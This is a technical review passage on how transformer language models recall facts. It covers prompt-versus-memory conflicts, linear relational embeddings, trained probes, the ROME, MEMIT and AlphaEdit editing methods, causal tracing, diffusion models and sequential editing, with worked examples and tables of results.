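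| Relation | Stored answer given | Rank correlation with size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| World capital | 30% | 0.48 |
| Athlete's sport | 22% | 0.80 |
| Book author | 18% | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7% | 0.77 |
| Company founder | 7% | 0.81 |

Larger models gave the stored answer more often for all six relations, but a model can't prefer an answer it hasn't stored, so Fouilhé and colleagues also tested the models without the false statements. Average recall over the six relations rose from 13% in Pythia 160M to 53% in Pythia 12B. No GPT-2 model, and no Pythia model up to 2.8B, named any of the book authors, so the book-author test can't show whether these models prefer stored or given answers.

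The correlation with size is weakest for official languages and capitals, the two relations where models with at least 1.4 billion parameters already recalled 85% or more of the facts. This suggests that much of the size effect for the other relations comes from larger models storing more facts, rather than giving them more weight. A fairer comparison would include only facts that every model can recall without the false statement.

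The size effect also varies between families. For capitals, the correlation with model size is 0.90 in the Qwen3 base models but 0.14 in the versions with further training. The further training made the Qwen3 models give the stored capital 10 percentage points less often on average, while instruction tuning made the Ministral models give it 41 points more often. In Qwen3 14B and 32B, the correlation with the frequency of a country's name disappeared. Their training data may have mentioned even obscure countries often enough for the models to store the capitals firmly, or the word counts may not match that data, which isn't public.

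Fouilhé and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare only the two answers in each layer. In every model family, one answer scored clearly higher than the other only in the second half of the network. This fits the idea that attention extracts the answer late, but it is weak evidence about when the answer is selected, because the logit lens often misses information in earlier layers.

Small changes to the prompt could matter more than model size. When 128 tokens about plant cells separated the false statement from the question, Pythia 2.8B gave the false capital 93% of the time instead of 29%. With the same text, many Qwen3 and Ministral models gave the false capital less often. Repeating the false statement once made every Pythia model choose the false capital at least 85% of the time.

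The wording of the question had the largest effect. After a false statement, Qwen3 14B never gave the stored capital when the prompt ended with a direct question. When the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of [country] is", the model preferred the stored capital 95% of the time. Without "Of course", it did so 71% of the time. The weights were the same in all three tests, so the model still had capitals stored when it scored 0%. These prompts didn't use the chat format that the model was trained on, so its behaviour in ordinary use may differ.

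## Relations as linear maps

Many layers of attention and MLPs lie between a model's hidden state at "Uganda" and the answer "Kampala", and their combined effect is far from linear. For some relations, however, multiplying that state by one matrix and adding a constant vector gives nearly the same answers. Researchers call such a map a linear relational embedding (LRE), after a method Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2000. If "capital" has a good LRE, the same map takes Uganda to Kampala and Kenya to Nairobi, so the model must represent facts about different countries in a common format.

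### Fitting a map from eight examples

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, derived these maps from the models themselves. They took the state $s$ at the last token of the subject in a middle layer, and the final-layer state $o$ from which the model predicts the object. In a prompt $c$ that expresses the relation, the layers in between compute $o = F(s, c)$. Near one example subject $s_i$, this function is roughly

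$$F(s, c_i) \approx F(s_i, c_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

where the Jacobian $J_i$ is a matrix that records how small changes in $s$ change $o$. Averaging over eight examples of the relation gives the map:

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} J_i \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i} \big(F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big) \qquad \text{LRE}(s) = \beta W s + b$$

Suppose states were single numbers and there were only two examples. At $s = 2$ the model's output is 7 and its slope is 3, so the constant is $7 - 3 \times 2 = 1$. At $s = 4$ the output is 14 and the slope is 3.5, so the constant is $14 - 3.5 \times 4 = 0$. The averages are $W = 3.25$ and $b = 0.5$. With $\beta = 1$, the map predicts $3.25 \times 3 + 0.5 = 10.25$ for a new subject at $s = 3$.

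The factor $\beta$ scales up the averaged slope, which turned out to be too shallow. For GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the best value was 2.25. The Jacobian lens takes the same kind of average, but over all sorts of prompts instead of the single-relation prompts used for an LRE. Each LRE prompt begins with the other seven examples as completed facts, so that the model answers with the right kind of object.

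Hernandez and colleagues tested the maps in two ways. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the LRE's top token, over the whole vocabulary, matches the model's own top token. Causality measures whether the map can be run backwards to change the model's answer. To make the model name Nairobi as Uganda's capital, the researchers take the final state $o'$ from a prompt about Kenya and compute

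$$\Delta s = W^{\dagger}(o' - o)$$

The edit adds $\Delta s$ to the state at "Uganda", and the remaining layers then run. It succeeds if "Nairobi" becomes the top token. $W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, because inverting the weak ones mostly amplifies noise.

### Which relations have a good map

The data set has 47 relations, including linguistic ones such as a verb's past tense. Hernandez and colleagues tested each model only on facts it predicted correctly. In GPT-J, faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half the relations. The table shows some of the factual relations.

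| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness (%) | Causality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92 | 99 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88 | 99 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76 | 94 |
| Person's university | 69 | 64 | 91 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 58 | 98 |
| Landmark's continent | 5 | 56 | 91 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21 | 49 |
| Person's father | 968 | 7 | 28 |
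| Company's CEO | 287 | 6 | 31 |

A linear map works well for capitals, though the data set has only 24 countries and fitting the map uses eight of them. Faithfulness for capitals stayed between 84% and 87% across four prompt templates. Linear maps work worst for relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J named dozens of CEOs correctly, but no linear method that the researchers tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. They suggest that there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

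Simpler maps were less faithful than the LRE, including applying the logit lens to $s$, adding a constant vector without a matrix, and fitting a linear regression to the same eight examples. An LRE that started from the subject's token vector instead of a middle layer was also less faithful, which fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early layers add facts to the subject's state.

Causality averaged 81% and faithfulness 59%. The causality test is probably easier to pass, because the edit only has to push the state in roughly the right direction and the model's later layers still compute the output. In the faithfulness test, the LRE has to replace those layers entirely. Hernandez and colleagues also chose the layer and the rank of the inverse to maximise causality.

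The map for an athlete's sport worked from about layer 7 to layer 17 of GPT-J and then quickly stopped working. The researchers think this happens because a state first collects information about its subject and later switches to predicting the next word. When they removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came right after the name, faithfulness no longer fell in late layers.

An LRE can also recover a fact that the model doesn't give as its answer. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and had it complete the sentence a third time. On 11,891 such prompts, about facts the model otherwise got right, its top token was correct 2% of the time. The relation's LRE, applied to the last mention of the subject, ranked the right answer first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. Unlike restricting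 the model to a set of possible answers, this method supplies the relation through the LRE and ranks the answer against the whole vocabulary.

The results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA 13B were similar. Relations with faithful maps in GPT-J tended to have them in the other two models too, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.71. Each model was tested on a different set of facts, so the results don't show whether relations become more linear as models grow.

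### Default answers and shared first tokens

A map can be faithful without extracting anything about the subject if the model often gives the same answer for different subjects. When Hernandez and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero, only the constant $b$ remained, so the map gave one answer for the whole relation. It still matched GPT-J 17% of the time on average. With the best $\beta$, it matched 59% of the time, so most of the agreement depends on the subject, but agreement varies widely between relations.

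In the continent relation, 74% of the answers are Antarctica, the same imbalance as in LAMA. GPT-J's map scored 56% on this relation, less than answering "Antarctica" every time would score on the full set of landmarks. The problem with the universities is that all these tests compare only the first token, and 29 of the 69 universities begin with "University". *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) found that Olmo 3 7B gave "University" as its top token for 54 of 91 people (59%). The model's LRE for this relation also has a faithfulness of 59%, so the map may do no better than always answering "University".

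The obvious control is to report how often a constant answer would match the model and count only the agreement beyond that. Balancing the answers, as BEAR does, would make a constant answer match less often, and scoring whole names would keep two different universities from counting as a match because both names start with "University". Measuring causality also helps, since a constant can't change one answer into another. However, the causality score could also be too high when names share a first token, because changing one "University of" answer into another may not require any change in the output.

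Tokenisers can also create default answers. Olmo 3's tokeniser makes the space before a year a separate token, so the model and the LRE both predicted a space for every president's birth year, and faithfulness was 100%. When Rohweder and colleagues moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness fell to 74%.

### How often a subject and object must appear together

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) asked whether the training text explains which relations become linear. They used the factual relations from the same data set, without the continents, and three models with searchable training data. For the two OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight points in training, between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. For GPT-J, they counted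 shared documents, which gives similar numbers.

They preferred causality to faithfulness because a half-trained model often gives the same token for every subject, which makes a map look faithful. Causality correlated at 0.82 with the average number of times subject and object appeared together, and less strongly with the frequency of the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) alone. Above a certain average count, relations had an average causality of more than 90%:

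| Model | Average co-occurrences per subject and object |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The stage of training made little difference. If a relation's facts passed the threshold within the first 41 billion tokens, the relation usually had a good linear map by that point.

OLMo 7B needed about a quarter as many mentions as OLMo 1B, which is expected if larger models learn more from each mention and forget less between mentions. But three models are too few to establish a trend, as Merullo and colleagues point out, and the two OLMo models come from different releases. The counts are averages over a relation and a few famous pairs can raise them a lot, so the thresholds don't mean that 1,000 mentions of Uganda with Kampala are enough to make that particular fact linear. Nobody varied the frequencies on purpose, so something correlated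 with frequency could be responsible instead.

A model can recall facts in a way that no single linear map describes well. Given five examples, OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but the map's causality was only 44%. These stars and constellations appeared together about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues then used the maps to estimate how often a term had appeared in training. They trained a random forest (a combination of many decision trees) on each fact's faithfulness and causality scores and the probability its LRE assigned to the answer. On relations left out of the forest's training, its estimates for objects were typically off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 for estimates based only on the language model's own answer probabilities and accuracy.

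Such a tool would be most useful for models whose training data is secret. A forest trained on OLMo 7B estimated object frequencies in GPT-J's data to within a factor of ten 65% of the time, compared with 42% using answer probabilities and 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was much smaller when the forest was trained on GPT-J and tested on OLMo, where the figures were 49%, 41% and 41%. For estimates of how often a subject and object occur together, LREs reached 68% on OLMo, compared with 67% for guessing the average.

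Individual estimates can be far off. Princess Diana appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data. The forest estimated 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's.

### Predicting linearity without the relation

Rohweder and colleagues proposed that linearity depends less on the relation than on what the subject's state already contains. To measure this, they placed each subject in a neutral prompt such as "Uganda is known for" and built an entity lens from the Jacobians $J_i$ of eight other subjects $s_i$ of the same type, here other countries. There are two versions:

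$$\text{NEL}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i\, s \qquad\qquad \text{CEL}(s) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i\,(s - s_i)$$

The second, contrastive version removes what the subject has in common with the other subjects. The researchers decoded the result over the whole vocabulary and recorded the rank of the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. If "Kampala" ranks high after "Uganda is known for", the capital is prominent in the state at "Uganda" before anyone asks for it. The score for a relation is minus the median of $\log_{10}(\text{rank})$ over its subjects.

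Across 28 relations in Olmo 3 7B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the faithfulness of the LREs, although the lens used no information about the relations. The correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when the researchers left out one type of subject at a time, and it rose slightly when they controlled for how many subjects share an answer and how common the answer's first token is. In the same model, the number of documents containing both subject and object had a correlation of only 0.46 with faithfulness. This conflicts only weakly with the 0.82 that Merullo and colleagues found, because their figure is for causality in another model and uses a different kind of correlation.

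The correlation was weaker in six other models with 6 to 27 billion parameters, ranging from 0.43 to 0.69. For Qwen3 8B, the plain logit lens did better, with 0.79 against 0.66. The original wording of the prompt gave only 0.34 for this model. The researchers got 0.66 by putting a line break before the subject, which they did because the state at the very first position was unusually large. With only 28 relations, a single relation can also change the correlation a great deal. For Olmo, the correlation was 0.42 before the correction for presidents' years, which affected two relations.

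The lens predicts much less about individual facts. Within a relation, the median correlation between the answer's rank under the lens and its rank under the LRE was 0.24. Some failures came from names associated with someone else. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens ranked "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust" among its top five tokens, probably because he shares a surname with the rabbi Henry Sobel.

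A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that maps for similar relations share much of their structure. An LRE adds a subject term, $\beta W s$, to a constant. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and for which Olmo identified both cities correctly. The LRE for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. With the same constant but the subject term from the LRE for largest cities, the result was still correct for 12. With a subject term from a prompt about currencies, it was correct for 6, and with the constant alone, for none. So the constant seems to specify the relation, and the matrix mostly extracts what the model stores about the country.

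This resembles the separate subject and relation contributions that Chughtai and colleagues found, but the evidence covers only two pairs of related relations. The researchers also wanted to test a person's father and mother, which would have been harder because both answers are names of people, but the LREs for those relations almost never gave the right answer.

### Storing answers in the subject's own vector

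*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why facts might be linearly readable. In this theory, the subject vectors hold the answers, whereas the associative memories of Nichani and colleagues give each subject a random vector and store the facts in weight matrices.

In their setting, there are $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, and each relation pairs the subjects at random with $N$ possible answers. Every answer has a code $v$ made of $6\log_2 N$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$, which is long enough to keep all the codes distinct. The vector for Uganda is a stack of such codes, for example $v_{\text{Kampala}}$ in the block for capitals and $v_{\text{shilling}}$ in the block for currencies. The vector for relation $j$ contains only the number $j$. A question then takes two steps:

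1. Attention adds the two vectors, so the model has all of Uganda's answers together with the number $j$.
2. The MLP layer applies the following function to every entry of each block $\ell$ and adds up the results:

$$\big[v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\big]_+ - \big[-v_\ell - 2|j-\ell|\big]_+$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero. In the block that matches the question, $|j-\ell|$ is 0 and the expression returns the code unchanged. In every other block, it subtracts at least 2 from entries of at most 1, so the result is zero. The MLP layer therefore only selects a block and stores no facts.

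The subject vectors need $6R\log_2 N + 1$ dimensions, so doubling the number of subjects adds only $6R$ dimensions to each. This construction stores the facts in the table of subject vectors instead of in the MLP layer. But the table has one vector per subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that the total number of parameters is similar to that of other constructions.

Real models don't have one row in that table for each subject. "Burkina Faso" takes several tokens, so any stack of answers has to form in the state at "Faso" as the layers process the name. In that case, the answers come from the weights of earlier layers, and the theory describes how those layers encode them in the state.

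To see whether training finds such a solution, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 subjects and up to 16 relations. With 16 relations, the models memorised every fact with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the 1,153 in the proof. When the subject vectors stayed fixed at random values, they needed 512 dimensions. The required dimension grew with the logarithm of $N$ for learned vectors and with a power of $N$ for fixed ones.

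Three tests support the proposed mechanism. A linear map fitted on some subjects recovered nearly all the answers for other subjects from their learned vectors. Changing the part of a subject's vector that held the answer for one relation changed the model's answer for that relation but not for other relations. In the third and most convincing test, the researchers froze the trained network, invented a new set of random facts and wrote them into the subject vectors. The network answered many questions about the new facts correctly without further training, which it couldn't have done if its MLP layer had stored the old facts.

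With too few dimensions, the models tended to give an answer that belonged to the right subject but the wrong relation, like "shilling" for Uganda's capital. At 48 dimensions they got 59% of the questions right, and 84% of their errors were of this kind. The correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. In models with fixed vectors and similar accuracy, this mistake made up 39% of errors. Ravfogel and colleagues compare the pattern to hallucinations in which a model confuses one capital with another. But a model that confuses capitals has the right relation and the wrong subject, and mix-ups with a similar subject made up only about 3% of the errors. All relations in their data also share the same set of answers, while a real model can rule out "shilling" because it isn't a city.

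Ravfogel and colleagues also studied chains of relations, such as the currency of the country where someone was born. To answer a chain of $k$ relations at once, their models need either an MLP layer with a width proportional to $NR$ or vectors whose length grows with $R^k$. A model that writes down each intermediate answer can look up the next subject's vector, so it needs little more capacity than it would for a single relation. In experiments with 2,048 subjects, models that did this were nearly perfect on chains of four, while models that had to answer at once got much worse as chains grew longer. Ravfogel and colleagues see this as a possible explanation for why reasoning helps models recall facts. But it can't be the main explanation for the gains that Calderon and colleagues measured, because their questions involve only one step.

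### Trained probes on five models

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked for linear structure in five released models. Claude compiled a list of 4,610 people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages with 42 relations. For each relation and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to map the subject's state to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. They trained on 80% of the subjects and tested on the rest. The table gives the percentage of answers that ranked first in the whole vocabulary, using the best layer.

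| Model | People | Companies | Buildings | Films | Programming languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 58 | 52 | 49 | 33 | 48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 62 | 47 | 37 | 34 | 45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65 | 51 | 46 | 40 | 48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 66 | 59 | 59 | 46 | 55 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 66 | 50 | 45 | 37 | 47 |

Larger models did somewhat better within each family, but on facts about people, a model with half a billion parameters came close to one 28 times its size. Recall differs a lot between models of these sizes, so the gap should be wider if the probe could read only facts that the models had stored. The gap may be narrow because the probe gets part of its score from regularities it has learned itself.

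The paper presents these results as a correction to Hernandez and colleagues, who, it says, found that subject states do not linearly encode the output embeddings (the rows of the unembedding matrix). The disagreement is smaller than this suggests, because the two methods that worked poorly for Hernandez and colleagues did not involve fitting a map from states to output embeddings. One decoded subject states directly with the unembedding matrix, and the other, used in the causality test, replaced the subject's state with the answer's output embedding.

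The two methods also show different things. An LRE is calculated from the model's derivatives at eight examples, so it describes how the model gets from subject to answer. A trained probe shows that a linear map can predict the answer from the state, whether or not the model uses that map. For Llama 3.1 8B, each probe has about 4 million parameters and is trained on fewer than 700 people. Testing it on new people rules out plain memorisation, but the probe can still learn that Italian-sounding names go with Italy, much as tuned prompts picked up regularities from their training facts.

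Applying the same probe to the token vectors, before any processing by the model, gives a rough idea of how much can be predicted from the name alone. For people, the mean reciprocal rank (1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 in second place, and so on) was 0.44 on the token vectors and 0.69 in the best layer. Much of the score can therefore be reached from the name alone, and the later layers add the rest.

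A further control used only T-REx facts whose answers each model ranked in its top three. The probes got 53% to 55% right in three models, compared with 14% to 18% for always giving the most common answer, so default answers can't explain the results. The probes could still have used clues in names. They scored 85% or more on the languages a person speaks but only 30% to 40% on birthplaces, which are harder to guess from a name.

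The experiments with invented facts have a cleaner control. Their facts are random, so a probe has no regularities to learn, and its accuracy fell to chance when the subjects' vectors were fixed random ones. A comparable check for released models would be to train the probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's control task (2019), another common check, trains the probe on random labels. It would be less useful here. Nothing could predict a random label for a new subject, so a score near zero would not show whether the probe relied on regularities such as Italian-sounding names.

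## What editing a fact shows about where it is stored

Causal tracing points to MLP layers in the middle of a network, but it only changes a model's internal states while the model processes a prompt. Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing the weights. If one MLP layer can supply Uganda's capital, changing that layer's output for "Uganda" should make the model name another city however the question is worded, without changing its answer about Kenya's capital. Researchers call such changes knowledge editing, and Meng and colleagues developed a method for making them called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

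### ROME's rank-one update

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the state into a list of neuron activations, and the second turns these activations into the layer's output. ROME treats the second matrix, $W$, as an associative memory whose keys $k$ are the activations and whose values are the outputs $Wk$. An edit has three steps:

1. Find the key for the subject. ROME runs short random texts that end in "Uganda" through the model, records the activations at the last subject token, and averages them.
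2. Find the new value $v$. With the weights unchanged, ROME searches for a layer output at "Uganda" that makes the model complete the prompt with the new object, say Entebbe. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Uganda is a" close to the original ones.
3. Change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^\top \qquad\qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^\top k}$$

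Here $\hat{W}$ is the edited matrix and $v - Wk$ is the difference between the new value and the old one. The columns of $K$ are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and $C = KK^\top$ measures how strongly those keys point in each direction. $\Lambda$ is a column and $(C^{-1}k)^\top$ is a row, so their product is a matrix of rank one, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. This edit changes the outputs for the sampled keys less, measured by squared error, than any other edit that makes $k$ return exactly $v$.

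The key represents only the subject, so the new value has to encode both the relation and the object. The edited layer therefore also gives its new output at "Uganda" when the prompt asks about the currency. The penalty in the second step limits the damage to other facts about Uganda, but it can't guarantee that there is none.

GPT-2 XL gave the new answer for 22.2% of 10,000 facts from ZsRE, a set of questions about relations, before editing with ROME and for 99.8% after. Fine-tuning a single layer reached 99.6%, so the success rate alone is weak evidence for ROME's account of how the layer stores facts.

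### Why overlapping keys damage other facts

Suppose keys and values have only two dimensions and both $W$ and $C$ are the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. To give the key $(1,0)$ the new value $(0,1)$, ROME has to change its output by $(-1,1)$:

$$\hat{W} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

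The key $(0,1)$ is perpendicular to the edited one and still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$, which used to return itself, now returns $(0,1.4)$. It overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so its output moved by 0.6 times the intended change. In general, the output for another key $k'$ moves by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k'^\top C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

If the vector $(1,0)$ stands for Uganda and $(0.6,0.8)$ for Kenya, an edit that moves Uganda's capital to Entebbe also pushes Kenya's towards Entebbe. The model may still answer "Nairobi" for Kenya, depending on how far Nairobi was ahead of Entebbe before the edit.

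The matrix $C$ reduces this damage for keys that are common in the sample. Suppose the sample contains $(0.6,0.8)$ nine times and $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ once each. The output for $(0.6,0.8)$ moves by 9% of the intended change instead of 60%. However, the output for $(0,1)$, which didn't move before, now moves by 64% of the intended change in the opposite direction. By this reasoning, facts about subjects that rarely appear in the sample are the least protected.

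The problem might be smaller in wider models, because four times as many neurons would halve the typical overlap between random keys. But trained keys aren't random, and countries may well have similar keys at any width. Larger models also store more facts, so more keys have to be kept distinct. It is still an open question whether keys overlap less in larger models. Researchers could test this by measuring $k'^\top C^{-1}k$ for the same pairs of countries in every size of Pythia.

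### Spreading edits and protecting other facts

MEMIT, which Meng and other researchers published in 2023, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, such as layers 4 to 8 in Llama 3 8B. It first finds the change in the state at the last of these layers that would produce the new object. If $R^L$ is the change still needed at that layer, $L$, then an earlier layer $l$ gets the share

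$$R^l = \frac{R^L}{L - l + 1}$$

Layer 4 supplies one-fifth of the change, layer 5 supplies one-quarter of what is then left, and so on, which divides the work equally. Each layer's weights change by

$$\Delta^l = R^l K_1^\top \left(K_0K_0^\top + K_1K_1^\top\right)^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of the edited facts and $K_0$ the keys whose outputs should stay the same. ROME forces the new value exactly, but MEMIT balances the new facts against the old ones. In the two-dimensional example, with $K_0K_0^\top = I$, the key $(1,0)$ would return $(0.5,0.5)$, halfway between its old and new values.

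Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing* that this division makes edits less precise. In Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, they added each layer's share directly to that layer's output and measured how much the probability of the new object rose. The last layer's share raised it by nearly 1, and the first layer's by less than 0.1. This gap is partly by design, because an early layer is supposed to contribute only a fraction of the edit.

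Every layer could produce nearly the full effect alone when the researchers calculated a separate change for it. Editing only the first and last of the chosen layers this way improved four existing methods by 36% on average. So several layers can each carry the same new fact, and it doesn't have to be spread over all of them.

AlphaEdit, which Fang and colleagues introduced in 2025, protects old facts more strictly. It multiplies the weight change by a projection matrix $P$ that removes every direction the preserved keys use:

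$$PK_0 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad (W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

If the preserved key in the example is $(0.6,0.8)$, only the direction $(0.8,-0.6)$ remains free. A change along it can still give $(1,0)$ its new value and leave the output for $(0.6,0.8)$ unchanged, but $(0,1)$ would then return $(0.75,0.25)$. If the output for $(0,1)$ also had to be preserved, no free direction would remain and the edit would be impossible. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits. AlphaEdit also treats a direction as free if the sampled keys have only small components along it, so it preserves their outputs only approximately.

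### Causal tracing and the best layer to edit

ROME and its successors use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing helps with this choice. They compared how strongly each layer of GPT-J affected the recall of a fact with how well an edit to that layer replaced the fact. If tracing reveals where the model stores a fact, edits should work best in the layers with the largest effects on recall.

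Hase and colleagues found essentially no relationship between tracing results and editing success. The choice of layer predicted success much better. They also tried other kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing results were related to success for one of these, but the choice of layer was still a far better predictor.

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, give further evidence that edits can succeed almost anywhere. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 new facts in 160 places across its 32 layers, covering attention weights, MLP weights and whole layers, and did the same for Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning nearly any of these places, including the attention weights, taught the model nearly all the facts. For Llama, they chose an MLP matrix in layer 22, far from layers 4 to 8, because changing it did little harm to the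 model's other abilities.

Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact. If these layers are interchangeable, tracing wouldn't need to identify the best one, but that doesn't explain why edits also succeed in attention weights and late layers.

The layer where a fact is edited may affect how widely the new fact applies. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, edits to early layers, roughly layers 3 to 8, gave the highest accuracy on paraphrased questions, with a smaller peak around layers 20 to 25. The early range includes the layers that MEMIT and AlphaEdit edit in Llama. The high accuracy of early edits fits the idea that early layers add facts to the subject's state, from which later layers can extract them for differently worded questions.

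Tracing and editing also test different things. An edit only has to outweigh the old answer, so editing a late layer could make the model output "Entebbe" while earlier layers still supply "Kampala". Edited models do sometimes return to the old answer when other text precedes the question. Hase and colleagues' result means that a successful edit to a layer is poor evidence that the layer stored the original fact. Because an edit can work without removing the old answer, the result doesn't show that causal tracing is wrong about where the model retrieves a fact.

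### The same location in masked diffusion models

All these models predict text from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with a fully masked answer and fills in its tokens over several steps, using the text on both sides. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested whether such models recall facts in the same place as left-to-right models. They compared LLaDA 8B with Llama 3 8B, and Dream 7B with Qwen2.5 7B.

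In all four models, causal tracing pointed to the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both models in a pair predicted with similar confidence. LLaDA is the stronger evidence for this shared location because its developers trained it from scratch, whereas Dream started from Qwen's weights and could have inherited the location.

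Park and Jo then used an adapted version of MEMIT to change 500 facts at once. In the diffusion models, edits worked best at the last subject token and much worse at positions after the subject. Edits succeeded in a broad range of layers, and the best range overlapped with the one from causal tracing but didn't match it exactly. Citing Hase and colleagues, Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring how well edits worked in each.

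Edits to the right location could still fail when the new answer had several tokens, and accuracy fell much more with answer length in the diffusion models than in the others. The method had searched for a value that made the model produce the answer when all of its tokens were masked. But a diffusion model writing "Bandar Seri Begawan" also has to fill in the remaining tokens when some are already visible. Including these partly masked states in the search restored much of the accuracy.

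The usual test set, CounterFact, can hide this problem. Meng and colleagues compiled this collection of false statements for testing edits, and about 98% of its new answers are a single token for LLaDA. In KAMEL, which Park and Jo adapted to study longer answers, 17% of the new answers are a single token.

### Editing larger models

Most editing research uses models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the computing resources that methods like ROME and AlphaEdit need for their large covariance or projection matrices. The matrix $C$ has a row and a column for every MLP neuron, so doubling the number of neurons quadruples its size. Larger models can still be edited, and the original MEMIT experiments included one with 20 billion parameters.

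Fine-tuning a single matrix doesn't require $C$. Yang and colleagues used it to teach 1,000 ZsRE facts to Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They had searched for the best location only in the 7B model, where they chose the seventh of 28 layers. For the larger models, they tried the seventh layer and the layer at the same relative depth, which is the twentieth of 80 in the 72B model. Each pair of figures gives the result for the seventh layer first and the layer at the same relative depth second.

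| Model | New answer (%) | Paraphrased question (%) | General ability before editing | General ability after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99.2 / 99.2 | 83.4 / 83.4 | 58.5 | 59.3 / 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.0 / 99.5 | 78.8 / 77.9 | 62.6 | 61.6 / 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 98.6 / 99.4 | 65.3 / 68.2 | 63.7 | 60.3 / 64.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.3 / 99.3 | 70.0 / 68.3 | 64.8 | 63.6 / 63.9 |

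*General ability is the average score on five tests, including mathematics, translation and general knowledge.*

The larger models learned the new answers just as reliably, but they applied them less often to paraphrased questions. Editing the larger models may require a different layer or different training settings, or their existing knowledge may be harder to override. The researchers didn't repeat the search for a layer and settings at each size, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

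The proportional position was clearly better for the 32B model, where it avoided a loss of general ability. For the 72B model, editing 9% of the way through the network gave nearly the same results as editing 25% of the way through. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a new fact has to go into one particular layer.

The position mattered much more for two other editing methods. RLEdit, which trains a second network to predict weight changes, succeeded on 37% of the facts in the 7B model. In the 14B model, it succeeded on 9% at the fixed position and 31% at the proportional one. UltraEdit, which calculates the changes directly, succeeded on 44% in the 7B model. In the 14B model, it succeeded on 13% at the fixed position and 34% at the proportional one. Most of the apparent effect of size on these methods therefore came from using the wrong layer.

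### Making thousands of edits

A model of any size can work well after one edit and still break down after thousands, because each edit slightly shifts the outputs for overlapping keys. It also matters whether the method calculates one change for all the new facts together (batch editing) or changes the weights repeatedly as new facts arrive (sequential editing).

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, made 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. After about 2,000 edits with either MEMIT or AlphaEdit, the model lost many of the new facts and became much worse at an unrelated task, judging whether a film review was positive. Making all 10,000 edits in a single batch still worked.

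Lack of space can't explain the breakdown. Specifying 10,000 new answers, each chosen from a list of 10,000, takes about 133,000 bits, while a single MLP matrix in Llama 3 8B has 59 million weights.

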